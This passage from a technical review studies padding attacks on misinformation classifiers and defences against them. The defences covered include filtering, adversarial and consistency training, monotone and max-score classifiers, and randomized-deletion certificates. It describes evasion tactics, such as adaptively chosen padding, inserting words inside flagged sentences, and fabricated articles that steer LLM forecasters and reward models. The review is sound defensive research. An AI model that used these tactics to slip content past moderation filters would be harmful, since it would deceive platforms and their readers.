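The detection rate was lower for the top 20 results, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the inserted paragraphs fitting the articles better. MAWSEO was not designed to evade the coherence detector. It already selects paragraphs by several criteria, so an attacker could add the detector's score as another.

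### Detectors on unfamiliar text

Tamber and Lin tested how well detectors work on text from different sources. They took short passages from search collections and inserted arbitrary sentences into those that answered a search query. They then trained two detectors to tell altered passages from untouched ones. The training differed only in the inserted sentences, which were random sentences from web pages for one detector and hateful sentences for the other.

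The table shows how often each detector flagged untouched passages, and how often it missed passages with random sentences inserted.

| Source of the passages | False alarms, trained on random sentences | Missed | False alarms, trained on hateful sentences | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search (2019 test) | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 26.3% |
| Finance posts | 3.2% | 0.8% | 12.6% | 12.9% |
| Scientific papers | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 12.2% |
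| COVID-19 research | 1.4% | 8.9% | 1.2% | 23.7% |

Tamber and Lin conclude that these insertions are hard to detect across varied topics and styles, but their detector trained on random sentences missed fewer than 1% of them in most collections. It did much worse on COVID-19 research, though, and the detector trained on hateful sentences missed many ordinary inserted sentences. That detector also flagged one in eight finance posts, perhaps because it mistook their coarse language for an insertion.

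These detectors work well when the padding resembles their training examples, but a platform doesn't know in advance what an attacker will add. A random sentence from the web is also about the easiest padding to detect, especially in passages as short as those in the largest collection, which average 58 words.

Tamber and Lin had GPT-4o rate how relevant passages were to a query, from 0 to 3. With ordinary instructions, it gave the top rating to about 42% of passages with random sentences inserted. When they told it not to give a 3 to passages with unrelated content, the share fell to about 10%. But its ratings of other passages moved further from human ratings, by an average of about 0.1 points on one test set and 0.07 on the other.

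About 90% of the altered passages still received at least a 2. The rating scale allows that score when an answer is mixed with extraneous information, so the result is not as bad as it sounds.

### Digressions in honest articles

Honest articles often contain text that has little to do with their main subject. Here are four cases that a filter would have to handle:

| Kind of text | Example in a true report about the reservoir | Possible remedy |
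|---|---|---|
| Quotation | A resident remembers learning to swim there | Assess it together with the sentence that introduces the speaker |
| Background | The same loan paid for the waterworks and the library in 1931 | Compare it with other reports on the subject |
| News round-up | Separate items on the reservoir, a school and a football match | Split the article and classify each item |
| Page furniture | A subscription notice and links to other stories | Use the page's layout to remove it before scoring |

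Attackers can exploit some of these remedies. If a filter leaves quotations alone, an attacker can put the padding in quotation marks. If it removes everything that looks separate from the main article, an attacker can put the false claim in a box at the side of the page, where readers will see it but the classifier won't receive it.

Splitting round-ups is more promising, because it also works on padding. If a program separates the library paragraph from the Brackwater story, the classifier scores the story alone and flags it. This only works if the padding is in one block, and an attacker can scatter it through the article instead.

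Studies of headline mismatch probably underestimate how much trouble these cases cause, because they used cleaned articles. Yoon and colleagues removed reporters' names and other non-essential material and checked for advertising phrases. Lee and colleagues removed web addresses and tags, and left out photo stories, infographics and articles with very little text. A platform would have to do the same cleaning on pages from thousands of publishers, each with its own layout.

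People may also disagree about what belongs in an article. Yoon and colleagues asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk about articles that their program rated as mismatched. The articles came from a conservative outlet and a liberal one, both with poor reputations for accuracy. Participants who weren't liberal judged the two outlets about equally, but liberal participants found the liberal outlet's headlines less mismatched. A filter that relies on human labels of what is off-topic could therefore treat political outlets differently.

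### How many alarms would be right?

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 articles and 1% of them are padded. A detector catches 90% of the padded articles and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

- 1,000 padded articles × 90% = 900 correct flags
- 99,000 other articles × 5% = 4,950 wrong flags

Only 900 of the 5,850 flags (about 15%) are correct. If a moderator needs two minutes for each flagged article, checking them all takes 195 hours. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

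The next table applies error rates from the studies above to the same 100,000 articles. The table is only a rough illustration because neither study tested whole articles. Lin and colleagues tested individual insertion points, and Tamber and Lin tested short passages.

| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
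| Worked example | 90% | 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| MAWSEO coherence detector, all results | 95.1% | 18.1% | 951 | 17,969 | 5% |
| Random-sentence detector, web search | 99.2% | 1.2% | 992 | 1,188 | 46% |
| Hateful-sentence detector, finance posts | 87.1% | 12.6% | 871 | 12,474 | 7% |

A platform could reduce wrong flags by running the misinformation classifier twice, once on the full article and once without the suspicious text. It would then flag only articles whose label changes from "credible" to "not credible" when the text is removed, since many honest articles should stay "credible" without their digressions.

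Suppose the label changes in 80% of the 900 padded articles and 10% of the 4,950 honest ones. That gives 720 correct flags and 495 wrong ones, so 59% of the flags are correct. The 80% and 10% rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them, but a platform could measure the second rate on its own archive of honest articles.

### Flagging, deleting and down-weighting

Once a program finds a suspicious passage, it can flag the article for a person to check, delete the passage before classification, or give it less weight.

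Flagging does the least damage when the detector is wrong, because the article stays intact and a person makes the decision, but it requires the most labour. Attackers can also trigger false alarms deliberately, as *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) showed. These false alarms waste moderators' time and may lead them to distrust the detector.

A program can delete off-topic text without a moderator. In the additive classifier, the library paragraph contributes −2.52 to the Brackwater story's total, so deleting it brings the score back from 0.42 to 0.90. Even if the program deletes only sentences worth half of that amount, the total rises to 0.94 and the score to 0.72, which is still enough to flag the story. But the program has to delete the padding before the classifier cuts the article to its input limit, or a claim that the padding has pushed past the limit will still be cut.

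At best, deleting the padding restores the label that the classifier would have given the original text, and that label may be wrong.

Removing off-topic text can also cause new mistakes on honest articles. Suppose a true report quotes several angry residents, and their words contribute 0.4 to the classifier's total. A paragraph of background in the style of a news agency contributes −0.9, so the total is −0.5 and the score is 0.38. If the filter deletes the background as a digression, the score rises to 0.60 and the classifier flags a true story.

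Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, provide evidence that deleting text can have drawbacks. They studied language models that forecast events such as stock price movements using archived news articles. An attacker adds an invented article to push the forecast in a chosen direction. As a defence, the model assessed each of the five retrieved passages separately before forecasting and removed those it classified as fabricated.

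This filter was designed to detect invented news rather than off-topic text, but it also removed much genuine material. It removed 99.7% of the invented articles, 34% of the genuine passages, and 47% of the genuine articles that the researchers added for comparison. With no attack, it changed 27% of the model's decisions. Rerunning the model without the filter changed 18%, so the filter itself may account for about nine percentage points. The forecasts did not become measurably less accurate.

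The models were much better at comparing passages than at judging them one by one. When Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one 94% of the time. A filter for padding might also do better if it compared an article's paragraphs with each other. But the platform can't tell the filter that exactly one paragraph is padding, since most articles have none.

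Down-weighting avoids an all-or-nothing decision. Suppose the program multiplies the library paragraph's contribution by 0.3 because it fits the article poorly. The total becomes 2.2 − 0.3 × 2.52 = 1.44, which gives a score of 0.81. The story stays flagged, and an honest digression treated the same way would keep some of its influence.

An attacker can get around this defence by adding more such paragraphs. Three lower the total to −0.07 and the score to 0.48, which changes the label. One was enough before, so the defence makes the attack harder, but not by much.

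The attention mechanism in Yoon and colleagues' network could set these weights, since it gives each paragraph a share of influence that depends on the headline. However, the network learned those shares to detect mismatched articles, so it may give a stray paragraph more weight because it helps reveal a mismatch. A misinformation classifier would need to learn to give stray paragraphs less weight.

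### Attackers who know about the filter

An attacker who knows about the filter can keep the padding on topic. They can also rewrite the first sentence of each addition to follow from the sentence before it, to try to get past a detector like the one Lin and colleagues built. Lin and colleagues didn't test this, but their detector caught a smaller share of the paragraphs that fit better, which suggests that the rewriting would help the attacker.

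Attackers can also alter existing text instead of adding to it. Zhang and Stadie took 46 genuine articles and changed one fact in each, such as a figure, so that the article supported the attacker's preferred forecast. Because the rest was still real journalism, a filter that judges how a text reads had very little to detect. It removed 35% of these articles, about the same share as it mistakenly removed of ordinary genuine passages.

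The table shows how often each kind of article reversed a forecast that had gone against the attacker. Even with no attack, 17% of these forecasts reversed when the researchers reran the system.

| Article the attacker used | Removed by the filter | Forecasts reversed, no filter | Forecasts reversed, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely invented | 99.7% | 74% | 23% |
| Genuine, with one fact changed | 35% | 32% | 32% |

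The filter made no difference to the altered articles. It was still useful because it forced the attacker to switch from an attack that worked 74% of the time to one that worked 32% of the time, and a single changed fact is less persuasive than an invented event.

That advantage may not carry over to misinformation classifiers. A forecasting model responds to what an article reports, so a smaller lie has a smaller effect. A classifier that uses only wording may hardly react to a changed figure. However, the attacker has to find a real article that one edit can turn into the story they want to spread. For Brackwater, they could use a genuine report that the water tests had found no lead.

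## Training classifiers on perturbed text

A developer can train a classifier on articles containing additions like the library paragraph, rather than removing those additions, so that it learns to label such articles correctly. Retraining worked for Lowd and Meek's spam filters, but they tested it only on words from the list they had trained on. An attacker trying to fool a retrained misinformation classifier will probably add text that was not in its training data.

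### The worst permitted change

Ordinary training adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to make its average loss on the training articles small. The usual loss is −ln s for a fake article with score s, and −ln(1 − s) for a real one, so confident mistakes cost the most. Adversarial training replaces each article's loss with the highest loss that an attacker could cause:

minimise over θ: average over articles (x, y) of [ the highest L(s(x′), y) for any x′ in A(x) ]

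Here L is the loss, y is the correct label, and A(x) is the set of permitted versions of article x. Suppose A(x) contains only these four versions of the Brackwater story, scored by the additive classifier from earlier:

| Version | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Three sentences about potatoes added | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Three library sentences with "said" and "Monday" added | 0.38 | 0.97 |
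| Six such sentences added | 0.04 | 3.24 |

Adversarial training works on the last version, because its loss is the highest.

The loss would be even higher with twelve library sentences, and it would keep growing with each one added. If A(x) sets no limit on length, this classifier has no maximum loss to minimise. Word substitution doesn't have this problem, since an article has a fixed number of words and each has a limited number of synonyms.

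A builder can set a limit, for example that the added text may not be longer than the article, but any such limit is arbitrary. The set of allowed changes is also too large to search. There are 1.1 million ways to insert one sentence from a pool of 100,000 into a ten-sentence article, and hundreds of billions of ways to insert two. In practice, builders train on a few changes per article and hope that these are close to the worst.

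A(x) should also exclude additions that change the correct label, such as a retraction, but a program can't reliably recognise those. And if the padding pushes the claim about lead past the classifier's input limit, the training example contains only council news labelled "not credible", which teaches the classifier to flag council news.

### Averages and matching outputs

Two other methods are often called adversarial training, or appear alongside it. One of them, plain augmentation, adds randomly altered articles to the training data and minimises the average loss. That average is 1.11 for the four versions in the table, with the two harmless versions counting as much as the two harmful ones. Augmentation takes little computation, but it may rarely produce the additions an attacker would look for.

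Consistency training asks the classifier to give the same output for different versions of one article:

loss = L(s(x), y) + λ · D(s(x′), s(x))

D measures how far apart the two outputs are, and λ sets the weight given to that distance. The first term is essential because a classifier that scored both the original and the padded Brackwater story at 0.38 would be perfectly consistent but wrong about both.

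### One training step for padding

For padding, a single step of augmentation could go like this:

1. Draw an article and its label from the training data.
2. Take a few sentences from other articles, some real and some fake.
3. Insert them at random positions.
4. Keep the label of the original article.
5. Compute the score and the loss, and adjust the weights.

To make this adversarial, the program would build several padded versions at step 3 and use the one with the highest loss.

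In logistic regression, step 5 changes the weight of each word by

learning rate × (label − score) × number of occurrences

The version of the Brackwater story with three added library sentences has a label of 1 and a score of 0.38, and it contains "said" and "Monday" four times each. With a learning rate of 0.02, a training update on this version moves the weight of "said" from −0.60 to −0.55 and that of "Monday" from −0.30 to −0.25. The weight of "video", which occurs once, moves only from 1.00 to 1.01. Repeated over many articles, these updates remove most of the reduction in score that a story gets from newswire vocabulary.

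The same step also raises the weight of "library" from 0 to about 0.04, although libraries have nothing to do with false news. Padding real articles with similar sentences pushes that weight back down. If the builder pads only the fake articles, or chooses the added text carelessly, the insertion becomes a cue in its own right:

| What the builder does | What the classifier can learn | Honest text that suffers |
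|---|---|---|
| Pads only fake articles | A change of subject means "fake" | News round-ups and articles with digressions |
| Pads both classes, always with text from real articles | A mixture of styles means "fake" | Reports that quote sensational posts |
| Pads both classes, always with text from the opposite class | The passage that doesn't fit has the opposite label to the article | Any article with a stray passage in a newswire style |
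| Pads both classes with text from both | None of these rules | |

Adding sentences from fake articles to real ones can make the real articles partly false, because those sentences may contain the false claims. The builder would have to take only background sentences, which requires a person or a program to distinguish them from the claims. The added text should also have the same range of lengths in both classes, so that the classifier can't use length as a cue.

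### Training on changes of style

Most published work on misinformation classifiers trains them on rewritten articles. In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) first used a language model to rewrite fake test articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. The F1 score of an ordinary RoBERTa classifier fell from 87.4 to 76.2 (out of 100) on PolitiFact, and from 82.1 to 52.5 on LUN, a collection of articles from reliable and unreliable sources.

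The SheepDog defence uses consistency training. For every training article, a language model writes one version in a sober tone and one in a sensational tone. The training loss penalises the classifier for misclassifying the original and for any difference between its prediction for the original and its predictions for the rewrites. SheepDog also learns to predict reasons why an article is fake, such as a lack of credible sources. A language model supplies these reasons for the training articles.

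*Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* compares SheepDog with AdSent, a system the paper introduces. AdSent uses a language model to rewrite every training article in a neutral tone, then fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B on the rewritten articles. It rewrites each new article in the same way before classifying it. The table gives F1 scores on PolitiFact.

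| Test articles | SheepDog | AdSent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| Rewritten in a neutral tone | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| Rewritten in publishers' styles (four versions) | 79.9 to 82.4 | 84.4 to 87.7 |

AdSent did better than SheepDog even on the style changes that SheepDog was built for. But the test set has only 90 articles, so its lead on each of the four style versions is four or five articles. AdSent's Llama is also much larger than SheepDog's RoBERTa. The main comparisons don't include a Llama fine-tuned on the original articles, so we can't tell how much of the lead comes from the neutral rewriting.

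SheepDog's training carried over unevenly to changes of tone. When the researchers made real articles negative and fake ones positive, RoBERTa lost 21.5 points on PolitiFact and SheepDog lost 11.5. On GossipCop the losses were 16.1 and 6.4 points. (Some of these losses may come from altered facts. An expert who checked ten of the negative rewrites found changed facts in three, mostly in quotations, but found none in ten neutral rewrites.)

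On GossipCop articles in a neutral tone, however, SheepDog caught 96% of the fakes but labelled only 7% of the real articles as real. Its F1 there was 39.6, compared with 70.4 for DeBERTa, a BERT-type encoder without adversarial training, and about 78 for AdSent. This is odd because "neutral" is one of the tones that SheepDog trains on, and something may have gone wrong when the researchers retrained it. If the result is right, a defence can do well on one test of altered tone and fail another.

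Neither system's training includes added text. AdSent instructs the language model to change the tone without summarising or expanding the article, so a padded story would still contain its padding when it reached the classifier. The rewriting might weaken padding that works through its tone, but a paragraph in the style of a news agency is already neutral. The tests also used fixed rewriting instructions and did not include an adaptive attacker, who would try many rewrites and submit the one the trained classifier scored lowest.

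### Training on malicious comments

Tong and colleagues' system, CogniDir, trains its detector on added text. Three language models wrote comments that stay on the article's subject and distort facts, confuse the argument or play on readers' emotions. After each pass through the training data, CogniDir measures how well the detector performs on each kind of comment and gives the harder kinds a larger share of the next pass.

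It computes the vulnerability of the detector to one kind of comment as

v = −a · ln q − (1 − a) · ln(1 − q)

where a is the detector's accuracy and q is the probability it typically gives to the correct label. The share of that kind in the next pass is v + 1 divided by the sum of v + 1 over all three kinds.

Early in training, the detector correctly classified about 82% of articles with distorted facts, 69% with confused arguments and 59% with emotional comments. If q equals a in each case, the vulnerabilities are 0.47, 0.62 and 0.68, and the shares are 31%, 34% and 35%, which are nearly equal.

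| Dataset | Test articles | F1, ordinary comments | F1, malicious comments, before training | F1, malicious comments, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo16 (Chinese) | 182 | 0.955 | 0.792 | 0.945 |
| Weibo20 (Chinese) | 296 | 0.936 | 0.728 | 0.947 |
| RumourEval-19 (English) | 55 | 0.822 | 0.552 | 0.812 |

Training on malicious comments recovered nearly all the performance lost to the attack. Other detectors benefited less consistently. On Weibo16, the same kind of training raised the score of GenFEND, another detector that uses comments, from 0.578 to 0.867, but raised dEFEND's only from 0.727 to 0.745.

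It is less clear that the changing shares matter. Tong and colleagues report that F1 fell by about 11 points on average when they replaced their formula with a softmax, which makes each share proportional to e^v. In the example above, a softmax would give 30%, 34% and 36%, almost the same as before. Unless the real vulnerabilities were further apart than in the example, an 11-point gap is hard to explain. The test sets were also small, so chance could have contributed to it.

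The test comments were of the same three kinds as the training comments and came from the same mix of language models. Tong and colleagues acknowledge not fully testing comments from other models or instructions. An attacker who knew about CogniDir could look for a fourth kind of comment, and the results give little evidence of how well the detector would handle it. The main results also don't cover the trained detector's performance on articles with ordinary comments, where false positives would appear.

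### Known and unseen attacks

To find out whether robustness carries over, researchers have to train on some attacks and test on another. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, did this with rumours from PHEME, as well as with hate speech and extremist posts. They distinguish a detector's average performance over all attacks from its worst performance on any single attack:

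average = mean of P(D, a) over all attacks a

worst case = lowest P(D, a) over all attacks a

P(D, a) is the performance of detector D under attack a. The worst case matters more if attackers can find out which attack works, because they will all switch to it.

In an initial comparison, ordinary adversarial training helped BERT only a little. The success rates of four attacks fell by 4 to 12 percentage points, and the strongest still succeeded 63% of the time.

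Chai and colleagues' own system combines adversarial training with two other defences. A language model rewrites each post several times, five detectors score the original and the rewrites, and another network weights the scores. They trained the system on three attacks that alter characters, words or phrases, then tested it on these and on a fourth that was not in the training data. The table shows the results on PHEME with and without adversarial training.

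| System | Accuracy, known attacks | Attack success, known attacks | Accuracy, unseen attack | Attack success, unseen attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 85.6% | 10.6% | 82.9% | 13.2% |
| Without adversarial training | 81.7% | 13.6% | 79.3% | 16.8% |

Adversarial training added about four points of accuracy on both the known attacks and the unseen one, so nearly all of its benefit carried over. When BERT alone replaced the five detectors, the attack success rate was 14.9% on the known attacks and 30.7% on the unseen one. This difference arose partly because the unseen attack was already the strongest of the four.

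However, the unseen attack also edits the most influential parts of a post, so it resembles the attacks in training. Chai and colleagues say they assume attackers know the detector's details, but in this comparison every system faced the same altered posts. An adaptive attacker would have searched for new alterations against each finished system.

Averaging over rewrites depends on an assumption that padding breaks. If the scores of the original and N rewrites vary independently around a mean that lies on the correct side of the threshold, at a distance δ from it, then

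P(correct label) ≥ 1 − σ² / [(N + 1) δ²]

where σ² is the variance of a single score. With σ = 0.2, δ = 0.2 and nine rewrites, the label is right at least 90% of the time. This works when an attack depends on exact wording, because rewriting undoes it. A faithful rewrite of the padded Brackwater story still contains the library paragraph, though. If the rewrites also score around 0.42, the mean is on the wrong side of the threshold, and averaging more of them only makes the wrong label more certain.

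### From word edits to inserted sentences

The best evidence on whether training against word edits transfers to insertions comes from models other than misinformation classifiers. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied retrievers, which find passages that answer a search query; rerankers, which order those passages; and reward models, which rate a language model's answers. They inserted a random unrelated sentence into a good passage or answer and counted the attack as successful if the score rose at all.

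They trained each model against one type of change at a time. One type consisted of simple edits to characters and words, and another of HotFlip's token replacements. A third, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes no words at all. It shifts the vectors that represent the tokens in whatever direction raises the loss, within a fixed distance. For inserted sentences, the training adds a penalty

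w · [max(0, score with the insertion − score without it)]²

which is zero unless the irrelevant sentence raises the score. The weight w sets the strength of the training. The table shows how often an inserted sentence raised the score after each kind of training.

| Trained on | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbations | 31.2% | 21.1% | 2.3% |
| Character and word edits | 29.5% | 23.0% | 1.8% |
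| HotFlip replacements | 30.2% | 21.8% | 2.0% |
| PGD | 28.2% | 20.1% | 2.0% |
| Paraphrases | 29.6% | 21.1% | 2.2% |
| Inserted text | 10.2% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| All of these except paraphrases | 10.4% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Training on edits to existing words hardly protected the models against inserted sentences, and it made the reranker slightly worse. Training on insertions protected them well, especially the reranker, and average performance on the normal tasks stayed the same or rose slightly for all three models.

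A likely reason for the poor transfer is that the two kinds of attack change the text in different ways. A classifier trained on substitutions learns to treat "footage" like "video", but this does not prepare it for text in which "video" is still there, surrounded by thirty new words.

Training on insertions also gave weak protection against simple edits, except for the reward model. After this training, the average number of simple edits an attacker needed went from 63 to 64 for the retriever, from 122 to 112 for the reranker, and from 98 to 163 for the reward model. Combining the training methods gave good protection against both kinds of attack, so the combination suits builders who expect both.

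Even after a retriever was trained on the kind of attack it was tested against, the attack usually still worked but needed more edits. Simple edits fooled the retriever on 99.7% of passages before this training and 94.8% after it, while the average number of edits rose from 63 to 161. Tamber and colleagues found that a smaller search budget made the trained model look much more robust than it was. The same may be true of many published defences. BeamAttack, for example, fooled a RoBERTa classifier trained on BERT-ATTACK's output, though usually by changing the text's meaning.

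The test of inserted sentences was much easier to pass than the tests of edits. Tamber and colleagues used different sentences for training and testing, but picked both sets at random from the same web pages and encyclopedia articles. An attacker would choose sentences that work. If each random sentence has a 0.2% chance of fooling the reranker, independently of the others, an attacker who tries 100 has an 18% chance that at least one works. Against the retriever, where the chance per sentence is 10.2%, at least one success is almost certain.

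A relevance score also differs from a misinformation score. An unrelated sentence makes a passage less useful to someone searching, so any rise in the score is a mistake. In the Brackwater story the mistake would be a fall, and the penalty would have to be

w · [max(0, score without the padding − score with it)]²

for fake articles, and the reverse for real ones. Nothing suggests that a misinformation classifier couldn't learn this. But a reranker has a query to compare each sentence with, which makes it easy to recognise text that doesn't belong. A classifier that receives only the article has to work out the subject for itself.

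### Padding has not had a direct test

None of these five studies trains a misinformation classifier on padded articles and then attacks it with padding. The closest experiment is the weekly retraining by Horne and colleagues. Their attack never changed in response, so the recovery they saw may not carry over to a neural classifier facing a persistent attacker.

An inexpensive direct test would be to train a classifier on padding from a few sources, then attack it with padding from others, including sentences that an attacker selects by querying the classifier. The test would also need to include honest articles with digressions, because a classifier that learned to flag every change of subject would do very well on the padded fakes but could wrongly flag these articles too.

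## Classifiers designed to resist added text

A classifier trained on padded articles may still fail on padding unlike anything in its training data. Some designs avoid this problem by limiting how far any added text can lower the score. They don't need to recognise the library paragraph as padding, or even as off-topic.

| Design | Why added text has limited effect | Evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
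| Score each part and keep the highest score | A harmless part can't cancel a suspicious one | Spam |
| Monotone classifier | No word can lower the score | Spam and malware |
| Voting over shortened copies | Many copies contain none of the added words | Malware, spam, unreliable news and satire |
| Checking each claim | A true claim doesn't change the verdict on a false one | Fact-checking, but not of padded articles |

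### Taking the highest score

A classifier can score each part of an article separately and give the article the highest of these scores:

S(article) = max(s(part 1), s(part 2), …, s(part n))

A new part can raise this maximum or leave it alone, but it can't lower it. An average would fall through dilution.

Suppose the additive classifier scores each sentence of the Brackwater story separately. Its constant of 0.4 is too high for this, because a sentence with no weighted words would score 0.60 and be flagged. If the builder lowers the constant to −1, the first two sentences each total −1 and score 0.27. "Watch the video before they take it down" totals 0.8 and scores 0.69, so the classifier flags the story whether or not the library paragraph is added as separate sentences.

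An attacker can instead add words inside the suspicious sentence. "Watch the video, a neighbour said on Monday, before they take it down" has a total of −0.1 and a score of 0.48, so the story passes. The guarantee covers only additions that leave the suspicious part intact. Dividing the text into 100-word blocks instead of sentences would be worse, because any insertion shifts the later boundaries.

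Taking the maximum also causes more false positives. If each part of an honest article independently has a false positive rate f, the rate for an article with n parts is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a classifier flags an article whenever it flags any part, and it wrongly flags 1% of legitimate parts, it would wrongly flag about 5% of legitimate articles with five parts, 18% with twenty and 33% with forty, assuming errors are independent. Keeping the rate at 1% for twenty-part articles would require a rate of about 0.05% per part. The true increase is probably smaller because parts of one article share an author and a style, which tends to make their errors coincide. A platform could use a higher threshold for longer articles, but an attacker could then raise the threshold by adding padding.

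### Learning which part is bad

Datasets usually label whole articles, so a builder who wants to train a classifier on parts doesn't know which part earned the label. Multiple-instance learning deals with this by assuming that a text is bad if at least one of its parts is bad. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, applied it to spam. Their model estimates a probability q that each part is spam and combines these into a probability for the message:

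P(message is spam) = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)

Training adjusts the model until these combined probabilities fit the labels of whole messages. Adding a part can't lower the combined probability, but even a harmless part raises it slightly. A message with twenty parts, each with q = 0.03, has a combined probability of 0.46.

Jorgensen and colleagues sorted 36,674 emails by date and divided them into eleven batches. They trained each filter on one batch and tested it on the next. In the test data, they added up to 500 words typical of legitimate mail to a random half of the spam. They set each filter's threshold so that 90% of the messages it blocked were spam.

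They also compared ways of dividing a message, including cutting it in half and sorting its words by whether they are typical of spam, typical of legitimate mail or neutral.

| Filter | Recall, no attack | Recall, 500 words added |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Multiple-instance, message cut in half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Multiple-instance, words sorted into groups | 0.963 | 0.927 |

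Half of the spam was unaltered, so a recall near 0.5 means nearly all the altered messages got through. If the filters still caught unaltered spam at the original rate, logistic regression caught about 15% of the altered messages, while the filter that sorted words caught about 89%.

Cutting messages in half failed because a large block of innocent words could outweigh the spam in both halves. Scattering the words through the message was even more effective, reducing recall from 0.673 to 0.506. Sorting the words into innocent and spam groups resisted both attacks because it ignores word position, and adding innocent words leaves the spam group unchanged.

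A stronger attacker knew the training data and the 500 words the filter used, and added every innocent word among them to all of the spam. Recall fell to 0.743 for the filter that sorted words into groups and to 0.057 for logistic regression. Jorgensen and colleagues consider all the filters defeated for practical purposes. The word-sorting filter's recall was close to the 0.757 it reached at best when they discarded the innocent and neutral groups. Those groups had apparently helped it recognise ordinary spam, and the attack removed that help.

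### Monotone classifiers

Adding a feature can never lower a monotone classifier's suspicion score, because no word counts as evidence of credibility. An additive classifier is monotone if all its weights are zero or positive.

The proof is short. Let xᵢ be the number of times word i occurs in the original article, and x′ᵢ the number after the attack. Insertion removes nothing, so x′ᵢ is at least xᵢ. The total therefore changes by

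z(x′) − z(x) = w₁(x′₁ − x₁) + … + wₙ(x′ₙ − xₙ) ≥ 0

because neither factor in any of the products is negative. The score rises with the total, so it can't fall.

A neural network has the same property if all its weights are non-negative, no unit's output falls when its input rises, and inserting text can only increase the network's inputs. Word counts meet this last condition, but counts divided by the article's overall size, as in Verma's models, do not. The token vectors inside a BERT-type encoder also fail it, because an added word can change the vectors of the words around it in any direction. Constraining only the last layer of a standard encoder therefore can't provide this guarantee.

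Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested the constraint on two public spam collections. Their attacker had full access to the filter and added the words with the most negative weights.

| Spam collection | Added words that got all spam past the ordinary filter | Accuracy, ordinary filter | Accuracy, non-negative filter |
|---|---|---|---|
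| 2006 | 7 | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| 2007 | 4 | 99.7% | 93.6% |

No number of added words could get spam past the non-negative filter, but its accuracy without an attack was much lower, especially on the 2006 collection, where it missed 18% of the spam. About two thirds of the messages in that collection are spam, so the filter's precision of 0.912 implies that it also blocked roughly 15% of the legitimate mail.

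The researchers also attacked MalConv, a neural network that detects malware from the raw bytes of a program. Adding an unused section to malicious files got 95.4% of them past the ordinary version and 0.6% past the non-negative version. The non-negative version was less accurate, at 89.4% compared with 94.1%. In theory, no files should have got past it because of the added section. MalConv fills the space after short files with a special value, and training had made that value a slight sign of malware. The added section replaced some of this filler, so the attack also removed evidence of malware.

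A monotone misinformation classifier's guarantee holds only if the classifier reads the whole article, because padding can push part of the story past the input limit and so remove evidence.

With a monotone classifier, good reporting also can't lower an article's score. Suppose training under the constraint gives "said" and "Monday" weights of 0, keeps the positive weights of "insider", "watch" and "video", and sets the constant to −2. The Brackwater story has a total of 0.7 and a score of 0.67, so the classifier flags it. A long, well-sourced report that quotes an insider and invites readers to watch a video of the council meeting gets the same score, whatever else it contains. Adding a correction to a false story can't lower its score either, although the correct label may then be "credible".

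Fleshman and colleagues chose tasks in which nobody gains by making a harmless item look harmful, but an attacker may want to make a true news story look false. If the classifier reads comments, one containing "insider", "watch" and "video" could be enough to get a true story flagged, and adding more text could not reverse this. Taking the highest score has the same weakness. Neither design protects against word substitution, such as replacing "video" with "footage".

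Fleshman and colleagues suggest using an ordinary classifier most of the time and switching to the constrained one when an attack seems to be under way. This would avoid most of the everyday errors, but the platform would again have to recognise an attack.

### Voting over randomly shortened copies

A classifier can use evidence of credibility and still limit the effect of a small addition. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) makes many copies of an input, deletes each element at random with probability p, classifies every copy and returns the majority label. For an article, the elements would be words, and an added word could affect only the copies in which it remained.

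This produces a certificate, which is a guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the label. Suppose that a share μ of the copies of a fake article get the label "not credible". An attacker adds k words. The probability that a copy loses all k of them is pᵏ, and what remains is then an ordinary shortened copy of the original. Even if every other copy gets the label "credible", the share of "not credible" votes is at least

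pᵏ × μ

The label can't change while this value is above 1/2. With p = 0.9 and a unanimous vote on the original, the limit is six added words, because 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48. The table applies the formula to a 300-word article.

| Words deleted | Average words left in a copy | Additions certified, unanimous vote | Additions certified, 80% of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 3 words | 2 words |
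| 90% | 30 | 6 words | 4 words |
| 95% | 15 | 13 words | 9 words |
| 99% | 3 | 68 words | 46 words |

To certify the article against a 100-word paragraph about the library, the program would have to delete more than 99.3% of the words in each copy, leaving about two.

The original tests were on malware, where files are long enough for heavy deletion. On one collection, deleting 99.5% of the bytes reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 96.5% and gave a median certificate of 137 bytes, or about 0.06% of the file.

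### The size of certificates for news

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to text, using RoBERTa as the classifier. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on shortened texts, then used 1,000 copies of each text to choose its label and another 4,000 to calculate the certificate, which holds with 95% confidence. Besides LUN, they used a collection of emails and SatNews, which contains real and satirical news.

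| Collection | Average length | Accuracy, ordinary RoBERTa | Accuracy, with voting | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUN | 270 words | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 words |
| SatNews | 385 words | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 words |
| SpamAssassin (email) | 228 words | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 words |

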